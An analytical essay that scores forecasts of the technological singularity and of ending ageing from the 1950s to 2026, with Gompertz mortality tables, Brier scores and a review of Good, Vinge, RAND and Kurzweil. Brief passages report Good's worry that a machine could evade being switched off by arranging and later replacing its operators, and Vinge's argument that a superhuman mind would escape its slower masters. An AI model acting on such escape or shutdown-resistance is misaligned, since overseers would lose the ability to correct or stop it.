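# The singularity and immortality through superintelligence as forecasts, from the 1960s to 2026

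## The two claims and how to score them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technical change becomes so fast that life before it is no guide to life after it. Most writers who expect one tie it to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Many of them also predict that superintelligence will free people from death by ageing. Between about 1958 and 1971, mathematicians, forecasters and science-fiction writers predicted runaway technology, thinking machines and much longer lives. Later writers combined these predictions into a single claim.

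A popular version of the joined claim comes from Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, a post on the blog Wait But Why. Urban adopted the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and wrote that superintelligence "could allow us to conquer our mortality". He argues that ageing is physical parts wearing out, and that a car would run forever if its owner replaced each part as it wore out. He thinks the human body differs from the car only in being far more complex, and that a superintelligence could handle the complexity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the claim more carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which argues that superintelligence would speed up medicine enormously and produce therapies that restore old people to youthful health, provided that its arrival goes well.

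The forecast makes two claims, that superintelligence will arrive and that ageing will be stopped, and either could be true without the other. Biologists might stop ageing without superintelligence, or superintelligence might arrive and ageing might still be very hard to treat. Bostrom considers the second possibility in a case where people gain only 20 years because the underlying ageing processes "for some reason remain unaddressed". Evidence that AI is improving quickly therefore bears directly on the claim about superintelligence, but it bears on the claim about ageing only through further assumptions.

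### Three senses of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and identifies three main groups: accelerating change, intelligence explosion and a limit of prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew the same distinction in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some of these senses are much easier to test than others.

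Accelerating change is the easiest to test. This is the claim that people use today's technology to develop tomorrow's, so progress speeds up. Sandberg discusses a simple growth equation, X′ = g·X^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. Suppose g is 0.1 per year and X starts at 1. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 6.9 years. If φ is 2, growth is hyperbolic: the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the curve reaches infinity in year 10. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think a real quantity would become infinite, and the sensible reading of such a curve is that some other process takes over before that date. But the doublings can be observed, and if the doubling times for a chosen measure of technology are steady or lengthening, that is evidence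 against hyperbolic growth in that measure.

An intelligence explosion is a narrower process, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, in which machines that are good at designing machines build better ones, which build better ones still. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, because below one the chain dies out. This is testable in principle, though there is no agreed unit for measuring an improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers made the idea easier to check by dividing it into stages that observers could see arrive or fail to arrive. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

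Yudkowsky attributes to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge the view of the singularity as a limit on prediction. In its strong form, this view holds that nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent, just as nobody can say where a chess computer will move without playing at its level. This is hard to disprove, because a surprising future fits it and a successful forecast might have been luck. A weaker form can be tested, because it implies that forecasters' errors should grow as machines become more capable.

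The strong form is also hard to reconcile with the claim about ageing. In the same post, Urban says that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do and promises that it will cure ageing. If the first claim is true, nobody can know the second. One could reply that we can be sure a chess computer will beat an amateur without foreseeing any of its moves. I think this is right about chess, where everyone knows that the computer is playing to win.

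Applying it to ageing requires knowing what the superintelligence is trying to do, which we cannot know if the strong form is true.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three senses together. Extending today's trend in computing power to 2099 contradicts the strong limit of prediction, because the extension is itself a prediction. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, because progress should outpace the old trend once superhuman minds are doing the research.

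### What "immortality" can mean

The second claim can be stated precisely in terms of life expectancy, the average number of years left to people of a given age at given death rates. 24 Kanal's Ukrainian news report *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* cites a US Social Security Administration table in which a man of 60 has another 21.79 years and a man of 61 another 21.04. These figures are calculated as if death rates never change. Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds at least a year of remaining life for each year that passes.

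Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any human has reached or could reach. Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, holds the verified record, according to NDTV's *Humans Could Live For 1,400 Years*. Life expectancy is an average, so it could rise by many years without anyone living longer than Calment.

Mortality hazard is the chance of dying within a year at a given age. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that over much of adult life it rises exponentially. The modern form of the Gompertz law is

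h(x) = a·e^(bx)

where x is age, a sets the general level of mortality and b sets how steeply it climbs. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, fitted it to US men in 2010–2019 and got a ≈ 0.000058 and b ≈ 0.085, with a good match from about age 40. At 60 the formula gives a hazard of just under 1%, and at 80 about 5.2%. The doubling time is ln 2 / b, here 8.2 years. This pace is remarkably stable. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940 and several other populations, in which the hazard doubled about every eight years after mid-life despite large differences in early mortality. Australians in Japanese prison camps in 1945 died at far higher rates than civilians at home, but their death rates rose with age at the same pace.

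If the hazard stopped rising and stayed at h, the average time left would be 1/h years. Bostrom uses this rule to get a figure of roughly 1,400 years, which newspapers picked up in November 2026. He starts from the yearly hazard for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which is about 0.0007. If their hazard stayed at that level, around 7% would still die in their first century, and half within about 990 years. The figure depends on the assumption of a constant hazard, and IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that Bostrom presents no clinical evidence that anyone could reach such ages.

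It also matters a great deal where the hazard stops. With the values for US men:

| Age at which the hazard stops rising | Yearly hazard | Average years left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.17% | 575 |
| 60 | 0.95% | 105 |
| 80 | 5.2% | 19 |
| 90 | 12% | 8 |

So a treatment that only halted ageing would do little for people who are already very old. Bostrom's 1,400 years require rejuvenation that lowers a person's risk of death to that of a 20-year-old.

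The formula lets us distinguish four things that people call "immortality." The mildest is curing diseases. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an intelligence explosion, but such a cure could still leave people far from immortal. If cures halved the hazard at every age and left b unchanged, a man of 68 would have the prospects of a man of 60 today, and his hazard would still double every eight years. Even cures that prevented nine deaths in ten at every age would shift the curve by only 27 years.

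Slowing ageing means lowering b. If b were half its present value throughout life, a man of 80 would still be ageing, but he would have the hazard that a man of 40 has now.

Freedom from ageing means that the hazard no longer rises with age. Some animals seem to come close; Kirkwood mentions *Hydra*, a small freshwater creature with no apparent ageing. People would still die from accidents and violence, so the constant that actuaries often add to the Gompertz formula for deaths unrelated to age would remain. Most forecasts of "immortality", including Kurzweil's, are forecasts of freedom from ageing. In an interview carried by Jefferson Public Radio (2025), he said "I don't guarantee immortality" and instead described a life in which people "keep going without getting older".

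Literal immortality would need a hazard of zero, or one that falls towards zero fast enough for the total risk over all future time to stay finite. Bostrom mentions mind uploading (copying a person's brain into a computer) with regular backups. Even then, he speaks only of vastly longer lifespans.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability, and an event that observers could agree had happened or not. Uncharted Territories' *The 4 Ways You Might Live Forever* cites a prediction market that once gave a 64% chance that somebody born before 2001 would live to 150. This forecast has all three parts, although its date is implicit, since the youngest people who qualify would turn 150 in 2150. It concerns maximum lifespan, so one person reaching 150 would make it correct even if billions of others died at 85.

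Most forecasts in this field lack at least one part. In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to rejuvenate him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter, rightly counts this as a miss.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports the claim with a date but no probability, and "biological age" has no single agreed measure. Other statements are looser. Kurzweil wrote in Fortune that he expected people would "largely be able to overcome diseases and the aging process" by the end of the 2030s, and a defender could interpret "largely" to fit almost any outcome.

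Forecasters can also change their dates. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, reports that Kurzweil now expects longevity escape velocity by 2032, while 24 Kanal quotes him as expecting it by 2029. It is fair to score each statement against the date he gave in it, because a forecaster could otherwise put off failure indefinitely by moving the date.

A claim with no date cannot fail. Urban quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's view that it is "only a matter of time" before biologists find out what causes ageing and cure it. If there is still no cure in 2100, that will not prove Feynman wrong. Chalmers saw this problem and defined his terms, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He also added an exception, "absent defeaters", for disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He kept it narrow on purpose, because the prediction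 would be nearly empty if a defeater could be anything that stops a singularity.

The probability matters because a forecaster who said 99% should be penalized more for a miss than one who said 55%. A common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 55% forecast scores 0.30 and a 99% forecast scores 0.98. One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, so the score is informative only when averaged over many forecasts.

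Claims about ageing are also hard to score because the answer may come long after the forecast date. 24 Kanal points out that even if promising treatments appear by 2029, confirming their long-term effect could take decades, because proving that people gain 20 extra years means watching them live those years. An end to ageing might be detectable sooner. The fitted formula implies about 220 deaths in a year among 10,000 American men aged 70, and about 440 among 10,000 aged 78. If the death rate of a large treated group did not rise between ages 70 and 78, that would be strong evidence that ageing had at least paused.

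Supporters and critics of the joined claim disagree mainly about whether runaway AI progress will occur, whether the pace of experiments and clinical trials will hold medicine back even if it does, whether human lifespan has a limit that treatment cannot raise, and whether people now alive would benefit.

The joined claim requires all four steps to succeed, so it is less likely than any one of them. If someone gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That person should expect the joined claim to fail, even though they think each step is likely.

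This arithmetic is easy to misuse. A critic who splits the same forecast into ten steps and gives each 70% gets a total under 3%, which is lower only because there are more steps. The later steps may also be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If superintelligence has a 70% chance and each of the other three steps then has a 90% chance, the total is 51%. The product also covers only the route through superintelligence. Ageing might end through ordinary biology without it, and the chance of that has to be added when estimating whether people will stop ageing at all.

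## Forecasts of runaway growth and thinking machines, 1958 to 1993

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design some of the first electronic computers and died in February 1957. In that obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technical progress kept accelerating and changing human life. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

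"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term. Near such a point, a complex function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no single limit. It is unclear from Ulam's sentence whether he or von Neumann chose the words. The sentence gives no date or probability and doesn't mention intelligent machines, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

Von Neumann discussed machines that build better machines in lectures he gave in 1949. A timeline by lukeprog (2012) in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes these lectures. He argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, each machine could build others more complex than itself, and the process could become "explosive". This idea is much closer than Ulam's remark to what most people now mean by a singularity.

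Ulam also reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war, he says, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it didn't come.

### The doomsday equation

The first forecast covered here that gave a date was about population. In *Doomsday*, a paper in Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

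Population models usually start with N′ = a·N, where N is the number of individuals, N′ is how fast that number grows, and a is births minus deaths per head. If a is constant, growth is exponential. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, biologists let a fall as N rises, because crowded flies compete for food, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is almost a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then cooperate better, live better and grow faster. They wrote this as

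a = a₀·N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. Putting this into the growth equation and solving it gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year, K is another constant and t₀ is the year in which N becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, the same curve as in Sandberg's equation, with φ equal to 1 + 1/k.

They then fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with a typical error of about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until doomsday, t₀, gives roughly the population.

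| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The formula predicted world population well for longer than its reputation suggests. Population stayed slightly above the predicted curve for more than thirty years after publication and fell below it only in the mid-1990s. The growth rate diverged from the formula sooner. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 14% in 2020, but actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020.

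The population growth rate fell because birth rates fell. For most of history, more food had meant more surviving children. In the twentieth century, people in one country after another got richer and chose to have fewer children than they could afford, so the growth rate stopped rising with population size. Population would have fallen behind the formula eventually in any case, because women can only have so many children. Few countries have ever sustained natural growth of 4% a year, and the formula requires the whole world to grow faster than that from about 2002.

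It is debatable how harshly to score this forecast, because it was conditional on past growth continuing and the paper proposed a way to prevent the outcome. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant, and calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate roughly in half, to a little over two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen a long way toward that level, mostly without any such mechanism.

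But some of their other claims sound much less conditional. They wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and that "our great-great-grandchildren" would be squeezed to death rather than starve. I count those as misses.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that Charlemagne could have used the population data of his own time to predict that date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All of these imaginary forecasts assume that more resources will keep producing more people, and none of the older data could have shown that this would stop being true, so their convergence is weaker support for the date than it appears. Run backwards, the formula also puts the first human 200 billion years ago, as the paper notes, long before the universe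 began.

Some writers on AI have since argued that machines could restore the broken feedback. In their account, more people used to produce more inventions, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow, adding more inventors. When birth rates fell, societies spent their extra wealth on things like tractors, which raise output but can't invent anything. Growth in the world economy stopped speeding up at about the same time, around 1960. If AI could do research, extra wealth would again produce more researchers, without the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

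I think this is a good explanation of how hyperbolic growth could return. AI must be able to do the research, more money must buy proportionately more of that AI, and no other bottleneck can hold growth back. The population data can't establish any of these conditions. They show that growth accelerated while the old loop was intact and stopped accelerating when one link failed.

### Good's intelligence explosion

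The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, developed the argument about machines over more than a decade. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being inferior to a man to being superior if it could do its own programming. Turing similarly said that year that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good used the word "explosion" and wrote that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, which might lead to a utopia or to human extermination.

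In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty in creating a thinking machine was to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than one with an ordinary baby's. People might educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

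Good gave medicine as one example of what would follow. It "would make giant strides every month", and the machines would have to deal with overpopulation "owing to the elimination of disease". This forecast about disease is already half of the joined claim, but Good says nothing there about ageing.

An editor of the book added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the same worry applies to the biology of ageing.

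The famous version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good published in 1965. It goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
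5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third follows for the first machine, at least if people designed it, because a designer much better than any human should be able to improve on a human design. I think "unquestionably" is too strong for the fourth. A superhuman designer made the second machine, so being better than people is no longer enough to improve on it. An explosion requires each generation to be a better designer than its own designer by a worthwhile margin. The improvements might instead get smaller until they stop.

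Good also needed to explain why anyone would build such a machine. A British computer expert, B. V. Bowden, had said on television that a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since people could already make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only human-level intelligence, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure.

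People often quote the conclusion without the proviso. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make". Gizmodo, a technology site, points out that quotations also tend to omit the paper's first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

Good thought the stakes were high in both directions. He estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant. By "surviving indefinitely", Good was referring to the species, not predicting that individuals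 would stop dying.

In 1962, Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". In his 1965 paper, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he mentioned an earlier argument that it would arrive "within a few decades".

The 1978 guess was wrong. So was the 1965 forecast, the only one of the three with both a date and something like a probability. Any probability above 50% gets a Brier score above 0.25 when the event doesn't happen. If Good meant 60%, the score is 0.36, and if he meant 75%, it is 0.56. A sceptic who had said 10% would have scored 0.01. "A few decades" from 1970 could mean three, ending in 2000, or five, ending in 2020, and the forecast was wrong on either reading. A defender could stretch it to six, ending in 2030,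 so the phrase is hard to score.

Good was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. The British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 computer scientists in about 1972. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, the median answer for human-level AI was fifty years, which meant 2022. The survey seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so some respondents may have rounded up. Even so, Good's dates don't represent what experts in general believed.

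I. J. Good's guesses about design were much better than his dates. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, do many calculations in parallel, learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and be good at ordinary language. This fairly describes today's leading AI systems. His hardware predictions were less accurate. He suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, and said that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980. The first commercial processors to run at that speed went on sale in 2000.

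He was roughly right about the kind of machine and wrong about how long it would take. Later forecasters also gave both a mechanism and a date, but even a correct mechanism is very little evidence for the date.

Good also became more worried about the proviso. By 1970 he was arguing that people couldn't rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, arrange for them to be well paid, and later replace them with robots. He proposed an association to study the dangers and hoped people would thoroughly discuss the safeguards by 1980.

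### What 1968 contributed

Ulam published the word "singularity" in 1958, and Good had published the argument by 1965. In 1968, a very large audience got a picture of a thinking machine.

Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good about computing and artificial intelligence while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to History of Information. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. HAL talks fluently, gives 1992 as the year it became operational, and kills most of the crew. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* argues that public hopes and fears about AI have generally resembled HAL ever since.

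The film is fiction, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. It used only part of what Good, its adviser, believed. HAL fails to meet his proviso that the machine be docile, but it doesn't design a better version of itself, so there is no intelligence explosion. Novelists had written about dangerous computers before the film. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), an American and a Soviet supercomputer are rivals, and one of them improves itself enough to take over the world.

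The other text from that year is *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of forecasts by fourteen contributors, including the weapons theorist Herman Kahn, who had recently co-written a larger book of forecasts for the year 2000. Reviewers returned to it when 2018 arrived. Bunk's *The 1968 Book That Tried to Predict the World of 2018* finds that its best forecasts were about computing in daily life: information networks using optical fibres and satellites, portable devices for reaching them, and a resulting upheaval in privacy. One contributor, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, expected weather and communications satellites to outlast the political usefulness of the Apollo missions. He also foresaw a data bank that "could be queried at any time" by users far away.

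The forecasts that failed were mostly about physical things. Charles Scarlott of Stanford expected breeder reactors to become central to American energy while natural gas faded, but the reverse happened. The meteorologist Thomas Malone wrongly thought people would be able to suppress lightning, probably by the late 1980s, but he was far ahead of his time in wondering whether rising carbon dioxide would accidentally change the climate.

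In the WSHU radio interview *What Scientists Predicted 2018 Would Look Like 50 Years Ago*, the historian Jill Lepore says that many of the predicted machines exist, but that the people who predicted them thought they would be wonderful. Neither review mentions a forecast of machines smarter than people. The book's successes therefore support the claim that experts in 1968 could foresee better computers and networks, but give little support to the claim about a singularity.

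### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought together the word "singularity" and the argument about thinking machines in an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both Ulam and Good. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, and disagreed: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

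Vinge lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, so he expected one of them to succeed within thirty years.

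The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. Vinge didn't want the deadline of his own thirty-year forecast to keep getting later, so he gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

Vinge was right that the event would not happen before 2005. His forecast that it would happen by 2030 is still open in December 2026, with about four years left. AI is far more capable than it was in 1993, but no system is yet a superintelligence. Vinge gave no explicit probability, but if "surprised" means that he gave the 2005 to 2030 window 90%, his Brier score will be 0.01 if the event happens in time and 0.81 if it doesn't.

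People may disagree about whether the singularity Vinge forecast has happened. His second and third routes to it include people working with machines, and he thought that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A generous judge could therefore say very early that it had happened. The better test is the runaway he calls essential, in which superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales.

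Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people assumed, in which case the computers of the day could fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If so, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed to continue it. Clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but chipmakers turned to parallel processors and total computing power kept growing. The absence of the levelling-off he described is modest evidence in his favour.

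Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. Good had made his conclusion depend on the machine being docile, but Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of subjective time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He thought building strict rules into the machine wouldn't help, because the rules would make it less capable and competitors would build machines without them. He also thought governments couldn't stop the process, because every advance in automation gives someone a military or economic advantage.

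He therefore expected people to take physical extinction seriously as a possible outcome. He mentions immortality only when he asks what would happen if people could shape the singularity to suit "our most extravagant hopes". In that case, he writes, people could become immortal, or at least live as long as they could make the universe last.

Even then, he thought, a mind of fixed capacity would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". To go on living it would have to grow, and it might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He did not estimate the probability of this best case or of extinction. In a 1995 Wired interview, held in Elon University's archive of predictions, he said he called the event a singularity because things beyond it are "completely unknowable".

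## Forecasts of longer life in the 1960s

Vinge mentioned immortality only as a possible result of a singularity that went extremely well. Thirty years earlier, forecasters were already predicting much longer lives. Most expected the extra years to come from chemistry, surgery or general medical progress, and few expected thinking machines to contribute.

### Campbell and Ettinger

The arithmetic behind Bostrom's 1,400 years dates back to at least the early 1940s, when Time magazine covered a meeting of American biochemists. The pathologist Henry Simms told the meeting that about one in 800 ten-year-olds died each year, the lowest death rate at any age. If people kept that rate for life, he said, life expectancy could be 550 years. A constant death rate of one in 800 gives an average lifespan of 800 years, and 550 is roughly the age by which half of the people would have died. Simms was describing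 how much ageing shortens life, and didn't predict that anyone would stop it.

John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine Astounding Science Fiction, anticipated the idea of longevity escape velocity in a 1949 editorial, according to Fight Aging!'s *John W. Campbell, Editor of Astounding Science Fiction, Described Actuarial Escape Velocity*. The idea is that people who gain a few years from better medicine live long enough to receive the next improvement. Medicine would have to improve quickly enough, but this wouldn't require anything more intelligent than human doctors.

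Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, wanted to help people who would die before medicine could save them. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), he proposed freezing them, because a body kept cold enough hardly changes for centuries. He argued that if civilization lasts, medicine should eventually be able to repair almost any damage, including the damage from aging and from freezing itself. Revival was uncertain, but freezing offered a chance of it that burial did not.

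Ettinger imagined huge surgical machines working day and night, for centuries if necessary, to restore a frozen brain cell by cell. He also expected intelligent machines to produce much of the wealth that would pay for this. But his case for freezing doesn't depend on machines, because any medicine capable of the repairs would do. The first person frozen under such a plan was James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, in January 1967. Nobody has yet revived a frozen human being, but Ettinger set no deadline, so no delay can prove his forecast wrong.

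### Stine's trend curves

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer who also wrote science fiction, thought other writers in the field were too cautious. In a 1961 essay, part of which survives as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he listed the highest speeds people had reached: 4 miles an hour walking, 30 on horseback, 128 by train in 1905, and faster than sound by aeroplane in 1947.

Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, but the speeds Stine plotted curved upward even on that scale. He extended the curve and concluded that it became vertical by 1982, when vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds". He worried that this date might be too late.

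Von Foerster's population formula, published the year before, also reached infinity at a finite date. Stine thought every important trend would reach infinity before 2000. He expected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates. According to the life expectancy curve, anyone born after 2000 "lives forever, barring accidents", and Stine asked whether his grandson should buy life insurance or accident insurance.

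His method had one impressive success. In 1953, US Air Force officers used the speed curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, and Sputnik did so in October of that year. But the curve soon failed. Apollo astronauts travelled at about 25,000 miles an hour in 1969, and no crew has gone much faster since.

Stine knew that the curve for each kind of vehicle rises steeply and then levels off. The combined curve kept rising only because people kept inventing new kinds of vehicle. The novelist and critic Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, called the results "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, but he took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough was coming. However, past inventions produced the curve, so it can't guarantee the next one. Near-infinite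 speed is also physically impossible, since nothing can travel faster than light.

The forecast about living forever has the same fault. Clean water, better food, vaccines and antibiotics each prevented particular kinds of early death, then stopped adding much to life expectancy once those deaths were rare. Preventing early deaths brings the average age at death closer to the age at which people die of old age. Living far beyond that age requires slowing or stopping ageing, which nobody had done at any point on Stine's curve.

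American life expectancy rose more slowly after the mid-1950s than before. The biochemist Denham Harman's *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging* gives figures of 47.9 years in 1900, 69.2 in the mid-1950s and 74.9 in 1989. The average gain per calendar year was about 0.39 years in the first period and 0.17 in the second. Stine mocked scientists for extending trends in straight lines, which he considered far too conservative. Yet a straight line through Harman's first two figures reaches 87 in 2000, when actual life expectancy was about 77.

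Stine came close to connecting computers with longer life. He expected that by 1970 computers might have as many circuits as the human brain, which he put at four billion, but he only asked whether people would use them to "solve the riddles of biochemistry and psychology". He based his life expectancy forecast on the curve alone, and mentioned recent Russian work in biology as a possible means.

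In the mid-1990s Broderick asked Stine about these forecasts. According to Broderick (1996), in *Re: PREDICTION*, Stine stood by them and replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

### The RAND survey

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US military, tried a more careful method. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. The experts never met as a group, so a famous or persuasive member couldn't sway the rest in discussion.

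Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of them were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

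The science panel first suggested breakthroughs that the world needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years, which produced a list of 49. For each breakthrough, members then divided 100% probability among several periods in which it might happen. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each member gave the breakthrough an even chance of having happened. They reported the median year and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In later rounds, members whose dates were far from the majority's had to give reasons.

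The experts' answers moved closer together. The middle half of their dates for repairing hereditary defects ran from 1982 to 2033 at first, and from 1990 to 2010 by the end. Across all the repeated questions, the typical range shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This greater agreement does not show that the forecasts became more accurate.

| Event | Median year | Middle half of answers | Has it happened? |
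| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine that understands printed IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Yes, in the 2020s |
| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 | 1983–2000 | No |
| Repair of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | Yes, about 2000 |
| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | No |
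| Brain–computer link that extends intelligence (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | No |
| Chemical control of ageing that adds 50 years to life | 2020 | Probably wide | No |

The panel agreed almost unanimously that ageing would be controlled, but disagreed about when. Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of answers typically fell between two-thirds and five-thirds of the time to the median date. For ageing, where the median was 56 years away, this gives a range from about 2001 to 2057. So even the optimistic panel members probably didn't expect success much before the end of the century.

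The RAND panel's median date of 2020 for control of ageing was an even-chance date. A typical panel member thought failure by then was as likely as success, so it would be unfair to say that the experts predicted control by 2020. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Gordon and Helmer's summary mentioned a life expectancy of over 100 only among developments that thoughtful people found "conceivable" by 2100.

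The IQ forecast did worse than its median suggests. Several panels also gave dates by which they were 90% confident, typically 1.8 times as far away as their even-chance dates. By that ratio, the automation panel would have been 90% sure of a high-IQ machine by about 2011, more than ten years before one arrived.

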